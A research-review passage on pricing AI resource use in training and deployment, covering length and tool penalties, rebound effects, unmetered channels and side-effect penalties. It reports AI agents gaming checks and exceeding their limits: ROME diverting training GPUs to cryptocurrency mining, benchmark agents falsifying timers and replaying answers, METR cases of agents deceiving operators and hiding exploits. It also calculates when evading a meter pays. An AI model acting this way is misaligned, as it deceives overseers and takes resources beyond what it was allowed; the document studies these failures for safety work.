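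A developer can prevent this move by counting every token of the response, as Arora and Zanette do. Another approach is to penalize signs of reasoning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct direct answers that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Their rate per thousand characters fell less steeply, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the model also shortened its answers rather than merely avoiding the words. However, a model could still escape the penalty by reasoning at length without these words.

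In the main experiments on length and tool charges, the models had few ways to get more resources. Arora and Zanette's models could only vary how much they wrote. Wang and colleagues' models could also run code or search, and Ye and colleagues' could open web pages and files. None could rent another processor, keep access to a server for later tasks or ask an outside model for help. These experiments are good evidence that training can make a model use an input sparingly when developers measure it. They don't show that the model would decline a useful resource that isn't charged for, and the hybrid models suggest that it may use one when training rewards the result.

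### When the price is too high

If a task is worth 1 point and each step costs 0.02, the V/p limit is 50 steps, so a system scores best on a 60-step task by quitting immediately. Finishing is worthwhile only if the price per step is below 1/60 (about 0.017), or half that if the system has only an even chance of success after 60 steps. At the original price, a 20-step task still earns 0.6. A developer who looks only at averages could easily miss the problem, because if a tenth of the tasks take 60 steps, the system can abandon all of them and still complete 90% of its tasks.

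The simplest length penalty applies only to correct answers, so a long correct answer can score lower than a wrong one. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of any length scores 0. A model that needed 12,000 tokens to find the solution would therefore score higher if it then gave a wrong answer. Responses of this length are not unusual, as the AIME figures show. Formulas that limit the total penalty avoid this problem.

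A limited penalty can still reduce accuracy during training. At α = 0.4, the highest penalty Arora and Zanette tried, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell further than at lower penalties. They think the responses probably shortened too fast for the model to adapt.

Arora and Zanette also found that a common step in reinforcement learning can make the size of the length penalty, α, almost irrelevant. Many training methods divide each reward's difference from the average by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose that all the answers to a problem are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer then scores α/2 above the average, and the standard deviation is α/√12. The ratio is √3 whatever the value of α, so cutting the penalty to a tenth would not change the pressure towards short answers on that problem. When they included this step, both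 length and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out of their main experiments.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that a tight limit on free reasoning made its decision-making models less accurate. Its length penalty begins only after a set number of tokens. Starting the penalty at 512 tokens roughly halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy on pairs of related decisions was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty. However, about a third of the responses without a penalty reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with about a tenth when the penalty began at 3,072 tokens.

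Wang and colleagues first tried adding a reward for making few tool calls to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to raise its total by making fewer calls without answering correctly, so they multiplied the two rewards instead.

Multiplying the reward for correctness by the reward for using few tools does not always keep a model from abandoning tools. When Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with their own implementation of the OTC method, it had almost stopped using tools after 300 steps, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. This did not happen with smaller models. OTC compares each attempt with the model's own correct attempt that used the fewest calls, so the standard can tighten as the model makes fewer calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can also discourage a model from exploring tools before it has learned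 when they help.

A model in this state has difficulty recovering, because training compares its attempts with one another, and if none includes a search, the comparison can't reveal that searching would have scored higher. Ye and colleagues therefore add a successful attempt from the training data to every comparison. When most of the model's own attempts fail, the added one scores above average, and training moves the model back towards using tools. With this addition and the penalty for missing evidence, the average number of tool calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes.

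## Whether cost pressure narrows abilities and reduces total use

Charging a model for resource use during training can make it use fewer tokens or tool calls. Drexler expects cost pressure to also remove abilities that a system's task does not need, including the ability to plan harmful side projects. Since 2019, general-purpose language models have weakened the case for this view. The growth of data centres over the same period counts against the idea that AI as a whole will use few resources if every system is economical.

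### How cost pressure would remove abilities

In Drexler's report, the AI counterparts of the race car and the bus are a text-translation system and a vehicle path planner. An efficient system for one of these tasks will never perform the other. Drexler's reason is that each ability takes up memory, training time or processing, and an ability that the task never uses brings no benefit.

Suppose that knowing legal vocabulary adds 3 points to a translation system's average score but incurs a 0.5-point penalty for extra processing, while being able to plan routes adds nothing and incurs the same penalty. Developers who maximise the net score will keep the first ability and drop the second. Any positive penalty is enough to exclude a useless ability, just as any positive price on resource use defeats the one-more-erg argument. But this holds only if the ability needs processing of its own. If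 the same parts of a network handle both legal vocabulary and route planning, dropping route planning saves nothing.

The safety benefit could be large. Planning a fraud in the middle of a translation job takes knowledge of banks, predictions of how people will react, and time to search for a plan. If the developers have removed everything that translation does not use, the system cannot produce the plan, whatever goals it may have learned in training. The developers also do not have to foresee the fraud to prevent it. Drexler writes that optimising for the task can "avoid a range of risks that have never been considered".

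He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that build other AI systems, writing that their optimised components will "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". But a lack of time is weaker protection than a lack of ability. A system that has the ability to plan a fraud but gets only two seconds of processor time per page may become dangerous if given two hours, while the extra time would do much less for a system without any knowledge of banks.

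Drexler also argues that whatever is missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs, except for what the system can infer. Inference has limits, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. He concludes that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, "will be reliably absent".

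When developers supply a risky ability as a separate service, Drexler suggests watching the pattern of calls to it. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service that could help put neurotoxins in food might trigger a warning. The system will not make that call if it can already do the chemistry itself.

### Why general-purpose models took over narrow jobs

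If developers build each system for one task, abilities the task doesn't need add cost without benefit. But developers first train language models on text about almost everything, and the same model can then translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. One training run serves all these uses, so each has to cover only a share of its cost.

Cost pressure can favour a less specialised system. Suppose a company could develop its own translation model for $2 million and run it for $0.001 per page, or adapt an existing general model for $20,000 and run it for $0.003 per page. The specialised model saves $0.002 per page, so it takes 990 million pages to recover the extra $1.98 million. A company with fewer pages saves money by using the general model, which can also answer chemistry questions and plan routes. Cheaper computing can make the general model the less expensive choice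 for more companies. If both running costs fall to a tenth and the upfront costs stay the same, the break-even point rises to 9.9 billion pages.

The company in this example counts every cost, as the argument about abilities requires, and still ends up with abilities it does not need. The bus analogy fails here because a manufacturer has to build every bus separately, whereas copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Drexler gives part of the explanation in his report, where he argues, using self-driving vehicles as an example, that pooling experience speeds up development and spreads the cost of learning. In 2023 he described general models with fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as an even broader form of pooled learning.

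Broad knowledge can also improve performance on a narrow task, which is why the translator in Drexler's report draws on it. Drexler argues in another chapter that developers can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world. That supports the idea of a safe translation service, but it makes the claim about missing abilities harder to defend. A translation system that can find the wording to reassure a nervous business partner has some of the abilities needed to manipulate one. A fraud-detection service has to model how people commit fraud. Optimising harder for such tasks may develop the risky knowledge further.

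Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but said that developers still fit general models to particular roles through training focused on one field, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and prompts that set the context. In his view, specialising models this way makes them perform better, cost less and behave more reliably, and general abilities make specialisation easier.

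Prompting a model doesn't remove any of its abilities. A company that tells a general model to act as a translator can give it another job a second later. Fine-tuning changes how a model tends to respond and may weaken abilities that the new examples don't exercise. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to write in the company's style has little reason to check whether it can still plan a fraud.

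Drexler called the task focus that developers achieve with such methods flawed but bounded, and he did not claim that specialisation removes the danger. He also noted that language models can readily act as a system with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. His reply therefore supports the idea of a service more than the claim that efficient systems lack off-task abilities.

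### What cheaper models keep

Some ways of cutting costs can remove abilities from a model. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. In pruning, they delete the connections or components that seem to contribute least on a chosen set of inputs. What the smaller model loses depends partly on its size and partly on which examples the developers choose. A model distilled only on contract translations gets no direct practice at anything else. Developers who want to sell one small model to many customers will also include science questions, conversation and code, which produces a cheaper model that can still do many kinds of task.

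Drexler's report had earlier suggested that developers could make narrow systems by taking skills from a broad and possibly dangerous system and putting them into compact ones. The compact systems could still learn new things but would lack the information, abilities and goals of a dangerous agent. He thought extracting and refining skills this way could be easier than learning them from experience alone. Developers choose what to leave out, so the proposal's safety does not depend on cost pressure happening to remove the right things.

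Small models have in practice stayed fairly general. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. These include GPQA, an exam in PhD-level science; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects; and LMArena, where people ask questions and compare models' answers.

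Price data support the same conclusion. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, so the savings were not confined to one kind of task. This is only weak evidence about any single model, because the cheapest model for chess need not be the cheapest for mathematics. The benchmarks also do not test whether a model can plan a harmful project, and a smaller model could keep its knowledge of chemistry but lose some of its ability to make long plans.

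Some current agents have risky abilities that most services do not need. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on three events in October 2026, in which agents in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. A security company might pay for an agent that can find weaknesses in websites, but a translation customer who uses the same model gets that ability too.

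### Falling prices and rising totals

Total resource use could grow even if every service used as few resources as its task allowed. Suppose a service does 1,000 jobs a day, using 2 kilowatt-hours and charging $2 for each. Its developers halve the electricity per job, the price falls to $1, and customers order three times as many jobs. The service now uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 2,000. Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect.

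AI prices have fallen by much more than half. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If use tripled every time the price halved, a 13-fold fall in price would multiply use by about 58 and spending by about 4.5.

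The price of useful work may be falling more slowly. One reader of the article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval. Another noted that AI companies have been making large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. A subsidised price encourages people to use more but doesn't reduce the electricity used per job. Estimates of the yearly fall also vary between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that put it at 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about 3-fold on another.

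Data centres meanwhile used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). The agency expected their use to double by 2030, and that of AI-focused centres to triple. In November, Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts data centres' total use at about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030.

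Spending has risen even faster. The IEA reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion of capital in 2025, and that this is due to rise 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

People have used much of the saving per task to do more demanding work. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy per query has fallen massively while much more energy-intensive uses have spread. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that video generation, advanced reasoning models and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per query as simple chat. If a chat query becomes ten times more efficient,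 and a user then switches to an agent that uses 1,000 times as much electricity as the improved query, electricity use per request rises 100-fold. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the most advanced models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, while a fixed level of performance has become cheaper.

These figures do not isolate the rebound effect, because models became more capable as they became cheaper, companies build data centres partly for expected demand, and the electricity totals include work other than AI. Researchers would also need to know how much AI people would have used at the old prices. Still, total consumption has risen despite efficiency gains much larger than those from length penalties.

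Drexler wrote in 2023 that language models are, in an evolutionary sense, "trying" to become smaller and more efficient, all else being equal. But all else has not been equal, and he conceded that greater capabilities tend to increase demand. More instances then run, consuming more resources and affecting the world more, sometimes in unintended ways. He added that Darwinian pressures favour agent-like tendencies on an evolutionary timescale, and that AI can evolve quickly.

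Epoch AI estimates that the number of agents companies can run grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the construction boom could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Running more agents can lead to more accidents even if each agent uses few resources. If developers halve the rate at which a service causes harm per job while the number of jobs triples, the total number of harmful events rises by half.

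As computing gets cheaper, cost also becomes less of a barrier to harmful planning. If a plan takes $1,000 of computation to work out today and the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same plan would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. An objective that charges market cost would deter the plan less each year. Developers could instead use a shaping weight to keep the charge per unit of computation fixed, but that would only partly solve the problem. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing, which suggests that models also need less computation to do the same work.

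Rising total use does not refute the argument about a single system's motive. In the earlier exponential example, one system stops after about 6.4 units. Ten million copies would use about 64 million units, yet none would have a reason to take more than its own 6.4. Total use grows because people decide to run more copies, and a charge inside each objective does not limit that. If off-task abilities survive, that does not refute the argument either, but it makes safety depend more heavily on it. If an efficient translation service could still plan a fraud, its developers have to make sure that the fraud would bring no net gain under its objective. A resource charge helps with this only if it covers the resources that the fraud would use.

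## Resources that escape the price

Penalising a system for using a resource gives it a reason to use less of that resource, but an equal reason to get it from a source the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose a translation service loses 2 points for each hour it runs on its operator's processors, but could do the same work on the client's idle laptop without losing any. A system that minimises its penalties will use the laptop, because that gives the higher score.

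Let p be the price in points of a metered unit, and s the points the objective still deducts when the same unit is used through an unpriced channel, for example for the extra computing needed to move the work. The system gains by shifting use to the unpriced channel whenever p is greater than s. For ten units at p = 2 and s = 0, it gains 20 points. A developer who doubles the price to 4 to restrain the system more firmly also doubles this gain to 40. If opening the channel takes a one-off effort worth 30 points, the system would gain by opening it at the new price but not at the old one.

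A planner would also cut its metered use as the price rose, so the gain would grow more slowly than the price. The table shows this for the earlier exponential example, in which success is worth 100 points.

| Price per unit | Units used if the system pays | Net score if it pays | Most it can gain from a free, unmetered supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 83 | 17 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 72 | 28 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 48 | 52 |

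Shifting also changes how much the system uses. When both sources are open and plentiful, the effective price is the lower of p and s. An off-meter cost of 0.01 points would raise use from 6.4 units to 17 in the exponential example, as the idle-machine price did earlier. If the off-meter supply cost nothing, the one-more-erg argument would apply again. Once p is above s, raising p further does not reduce total use. The developer has to raise s by closing the channel or extending the meter to cover it.

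The condition identifies only which behaviour scores best. A planner might work out that the shift raises its score, but training can favour the shift without any planning, as when hybrid models moved their reasoning into the mode that earned a larger reward.

### Unmeasured work and omitted attributes

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour of either kind of effort is equally tiring, that the contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, and that a job done without any care is worth nothing. Among contracts in which pay is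 a linear function of measured performance, the best one then includes no bonus for finishing on time.

Suppose the contractor is happy to work eight hours a day, and the value of the job is the hours spent on care multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for four hours of each, which gives a value of 16. If the homeowner adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor earns the most by spending every hour on speed, and the value falls to zero.

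The result is this extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is larger if doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier, and smaller if it makes the unmeasured work harder. The best charge on a resource probably depends on its effect on unmeasured resources in the same way. A charge on tokens may also save readers' time, which nobody measures, because shorter answers are quicker to read. But an hour on the client's laptop is almost a perfect substitute for an hour on a rented processor, so a charge on one shifts work to the other.

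Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways of dealing with this besides weakening the bonus. An employer can forbid outside activities, and has most reason to do so when the main job is hard to measure. For an AI system, that could mean blocking access to machines the operator can't meter, which raises s without changing p. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This suits Drexler's model of separate services. A developer could charge a service heavily for processor time if its output is easy to check, and lightly if careless work would go unnoticed.

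*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the economists' result to AI. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, and the paper treats it as a consequence of evaluating only part of what matters.

A second theoretical result concerns things the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world with several attributes that people value, where increasing any one of them uses limited resources. A robot's objective rewards only some of these attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that its objective rewards.

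"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. People value four attributes of the service, which are its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100 or less. Suppose that each attribute starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below 0. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to 0. Its score would rise from 10 to 14.1, while the total value to people would fall from 20 to 14.1.

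Omitting attributes doesn't always lead to a worse state, because some of them may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce the first condition, since each further gain in a rewarded attribute is worth less to people than the one before.

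A priced system's objective rewards saving processor time but may omit the client's time. If so, the system would waste an hour of the client's time to save one second of processing. A bounded task limits this somewhat, because the system has no reason to economise further once its metered use reaches zero. In the exponential example at a price of 2, it has only about 13 points of charges to avoid. But this cap on the system's gain doesn't limit the burden it can shift onto other people.

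One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is for people to update the objective regularly, as developers do when they find an unpriced channel and add it to the meter. They prove that this can produce steady improvement if the objective rewards the attributes that currently matter most, the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and the robot doesn't lower an omitted attribute without gaining something from it. Without that last assumption, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. The problem also disappears if the robot has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.

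### Resources that nobody had counted

An optimiser doesn't need foresight to find a resource that its designers overlooked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, circuits and simulated creatures. The software makes many random variants, keeps those that score best, and varies them again. This process has no desires, so the accounts are evidence about what selection favours. They provide little evidence of how often optimisers find overlooked resources, because the 32 stories were picked for being surprising.

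Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly. Thompson then disabled the parts of the chip not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. It had come to depend on some subtle electromagnetic link with those parts, as well as on the laboratory's temperature and the quirks of that particular chip. Counting only the connected parts would have left out some of what the circuit used.

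Some simulated creatures got free energy from errors in the simulated physics. In Karl Sims's swimming experiments, small errors built up when a creature moved fast, and selection favoured creatures that twitched small body parts to propel themselves with those errors. A later simulator, by Cheney and colleagues, saved computing by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures then evolved with very few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between steps, and the force that the simulator applied to push them out carried them along.

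In another project, researchers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, and limited the processor time its programs could use but not the elapsed time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

A program can also use resources that belong to somebody else. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include these moves, ran out of memory and crashed. A charge for the player's own memory would not have discouraged this.

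In several of these cases, the researchers fixed the simulator or the scoring and continued. Sims's creatures later evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. This supports updating an objective as people find gaps in it, but the researchers could stop a simulation and start again, and none of their creatures could interfere with the fix.

### Mining on the training servers

ROME, a 30-billion-parameter language-model agent for software tasks, used expensive hardware for something nobody had asked for. The Alibaba team that built ROME describes it in *Let It Flow* (2025). They trained it by reinforcement learning in isolated simulated computers, where it could run code and use tools.

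Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. In one case, it had also opened a connection to an outside machine, of a kind that can bypass firewall filtering.

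The team reports that this behaviour was neither requested in the prompts nor required for the tasks. ROME received a positive reward only if its work passed all the unit tests (automatic checks on the code), and mining did not help it pass them. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. But mining would be instrumental in the convergence thesis's sense only if the proceeds helped with the task.

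The reward described in the paper did not penalize computing use either. It did include a discount that gave less credit to steps taken long before the end of a successful attempt. At a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a step 20 places before the end gets 36% of the credit that the final step gets. The team says this tends to shorten attempts, but the discount depends on the number of steps, not on how much hardware each step uses.

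ROME's case is closer to the earlier one of a system that is indifferent to useless acquisitions because its objective doesn't count waste, so ROME was not evading a price. Since mining added nothing to the score, any charge that covered the GPUs it used would have made an attempt with mining score lower than the same attempt without it. A charge on the model's own tokens would have had almost no effect, because a short command can start a program that runs for hours.

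The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. The firewall kept a record outside the training system and monitored for unauthorised traffic in general, so it could detect mining without anyone having predicted it. The team then built tasks containing security traps, paired them with examples of safe solutions, and used these in later training.

### Interfering with the meter

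When a system borrows a client's laptop, the operator's record remains accurate but incomplete. A system can also falsify the record. This is harder to contain because it can remove the price from every metered resource, including those the system couldn't have got elsewhere.

The clearest figures come from benchmarks that score programs on speed, which in effect charge them for time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) had AI agents write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a GPU. Runtime checks and a language model's review of the code led to the rejection of 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of all submissions, 3.3% interfered with the timing functions to make them report falsely short run times. Another 2.5% did work where the timer did not record it, and 1.6% saved correct answers during the accuracy check and replayed them in the timed run. The most common exploit,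 at 6.4%, was to gain speed by calculating less precisely than the task required.

These percentages include only the cheating that the checks caught. They also come from agents competing to be fast, and an agent with less to gain from speed might cheat less.

*CANN Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark for another type of AI chip, includes protections against such exploits in its specification. The program under test must do all the work itself, on the chip whose time the benchmark measures. The evaluator controls the whole measurement path and rejects a run if the timing is no longer reliable. A resource meter needs the same protections.

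Rejecting a run deters tampering only if the operator catches tampering often enough. In the exponential example with a price of 2, a system that leaves the meter alone scores 83. It would score almost 100 if it disabled the meter unnoticed, and we assume it would score 0 if caught. Tampering has the higher expected score unless the operator catches at least 17% of attempts. The operator has to catch 28% at a price of 4 and 52% at a price of 10, so a developer who raises the price also needs better detection.

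Another difficulty is that a developer who charges for resource use only during evaluations may select for systems that are frugal only during evaluations. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. When Ofria made the inputs match normal conditions, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed the test and then multiplied quickly. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast they copied themselves in the real environment.

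Language-model agents cheat in other kinds of task as well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the evaluation group's pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to the summary in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators or both. On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself afterwards so that checks on the files would not reveal it. Another saw the right answer by accident and gave a wider margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

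These incidents matter for metering, even though they did not involve resource charges, because an agent might alter a usage log too. An agent that hides how it got an answer could also give a misleading forecast of the resources a job will use.

Some of this behaviour involves explicit reasoning, so it is more than a habit left over from training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to. It cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include a written rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. It also reports that exploits are taking more steps and becoming more complex. A model that reasons this way can look for gaps in the meter, whereas Ofria's organisms could find them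 only by chance.

### Can a charge on thinking protect itself?

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that a charge on thinking might make a system less likely to find ways around the charge, though it accepts that developers will probably never specify such a charge without gaps. Some possible plans would escape the charge, but a system that stops at the first good enough plan will usually find an ordinary one first if ordinary plans are plentiful.

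The earlier slot machine example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that one ticket in a thousand lets the player escape the charge, and that the player always uses it. At a cost of 0.02 per ticket, the player settles for 0.8 and finds the escape in about 0.5% of games. At a cost of 0.00005, the player holds out for 0.99 and finds the escape in about 9% of games.

However, the higher charge also makes escaping more valuable. A player who stops optimally has expected net winnings equal to the lowest ticket worth accepting. A player who could draw for free would eventually win almost 1, so escaping is worth about 0.2 at the higher charge and only 0.01 at the lower one. A high charge therefore makes an escape less likely if the system tries plans in random order. But if the system can guess where the most valuable plans are, a high charge gives it a reason to look for escapes first, and the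 written reasoning in MIRI's survey suggests that current models can sometimes make such guesses.

The argument also applies only to a system's own planning. During training, a model may make millions of attempts, and its reward doesn't subtract anything for the total computing they use. An escape that turns up once in 10,000 attempts can then score well and become more common. The post lists the computing used in training among its unresolved questions.

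The post itself raises another objection. A single full escape removes the charge, and with it the system's reason to stop searching early. From the next step on, the system maximises as hard as it can. If the chance of escape is 1% at each step, the chance that the system is still under the charge after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 500 steps it is less than 1%. Keeping that chance at 90% requires a risk per step of about 0.1% over 100 steps, or about 0.001% over 10,000 steps.

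Avoiding part of the charge can make a system more likely to find another escape, because it searches for longer at the next step. In the slot machine, cutting the cost of a ticket from 0.02 to 0.005 doubles the chance of finding the escape, from about 0.5% to 1%. According to the post, this feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour that are hard to predict, for example when developers adjust the charge.

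One reader of the post suggested charging for negentropy, roughly the usable order that physical processes consume, instead of computing time or energy. The reader thought this would make the system "genuinely bounded". It would leave the system fewer ways to use resources without being charged, since work on a borrowed laptop consumes negentropy too. But it would require measuring consumption on the laptop and everything else the system could reach, and distinguishing the system's own consumption from everyone else's.

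According to the post, keeping the total risk low would take a very small chance of escape at each step, a limited number of steps, or some further technique. A bounded task can limit the number of steps. If a service finishes each request in ten steps and the operator then restores the meter, a 1% risk per step leaves a 90% chance of finishing a request without an escape. Over 1,000 requests, about 96 would still include an escape. Restoring the meter works only if the escape leaves nothing behind. If the system has moved its work to a machine outside the operator's control, that work can continue after the meter is restored.

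## Charging for side effects and for gains in power

A resource price does not prevent harm that takes few resources. For example, if the objective of a service that tidies a client's files subtracts 0.1 points for each gigabyte it stores, the service can raise its score by 5 points with one command that deletes the only copy of a 50-gigabyte archive.

Drexler's condition that the objective also penalise off-task effects would cover such damage. Developers could add a penalty for deleting archives, but they would need a separate one for every other kind of damage. Several researchers have instead looked for one general measure of how much a system changes the world.

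Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × deviation from the task reward, where deviation is how far the world has moved from some baseline and β scales the penalty. They give the examples of an agent that can save time by walking through a vase and one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If breaking either carried a 10-point penalty, the agent would walk around the vase rather than take a shortcut worth 2 points, but it would break the eggs for an omelette worth 50. A flat rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

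### The world with and without the system

Drexler cites Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, who give a system the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the task score, R is the system's impact and μ is the price of impact. They put an upper limit on u but none on R. If u runs from 0 to 1, no plan with an impact above 1/μ can beat doing nothing, which is the V/p limit again with impact in place of resources.

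The baseline is a world in which the system was never turned on. To make that a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system then compares the future it predicts if the signal arrives with the one it predicts if the gas blocks it.

Every action changes the position of some atoms, so the comparison needs a coarser description of the world. One proposal uses millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. R is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values. People don't have to care about these quantities themselves, since the hope is that a system could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Unpredictable consequences count for little. If the system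 makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, its impact is still low, because it could not have foreseen the result.

A system with no impact is useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein also look for ways to let wanted effects through. Developers could exempt the system's written answer from the charge, but then the charge would not make the answer safe. In another approach, the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its pick if the signal fails. The developers announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others, which would happen by luck one time in a thousand. The system compares only worlds in which they announce success, so it can make success more likely without being charged, but it is still charged for any other change.

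Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this work, still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

### States that become unreachable

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what an agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, and falls towards 0 as the state takes longer to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss over all possible states:

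deviation = average over states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0)

Suppose an agent can reach all ten states of a small world. Pushing a box into a corner puts six states permanently out of reach, and pushing it sideways puts one out of reach. If we ignore travel time, relative reachability gives deviations of 0.6 and 0.1. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases. It would also penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. In a test with a similar box, agents using the simpler measure pushed it into the corner, while agents using relative reachability did not.

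The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. It also ignores gains, so an agent that acquires a thousand servers and loses no options receives no penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, charge for gains as well as losses. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system some auxiliary goals besides its task. The system doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them. Since power is useful for many goals, a rise in ability across the auxiliary goals is a rough sign of a gain in power. The formula is

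R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the system could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
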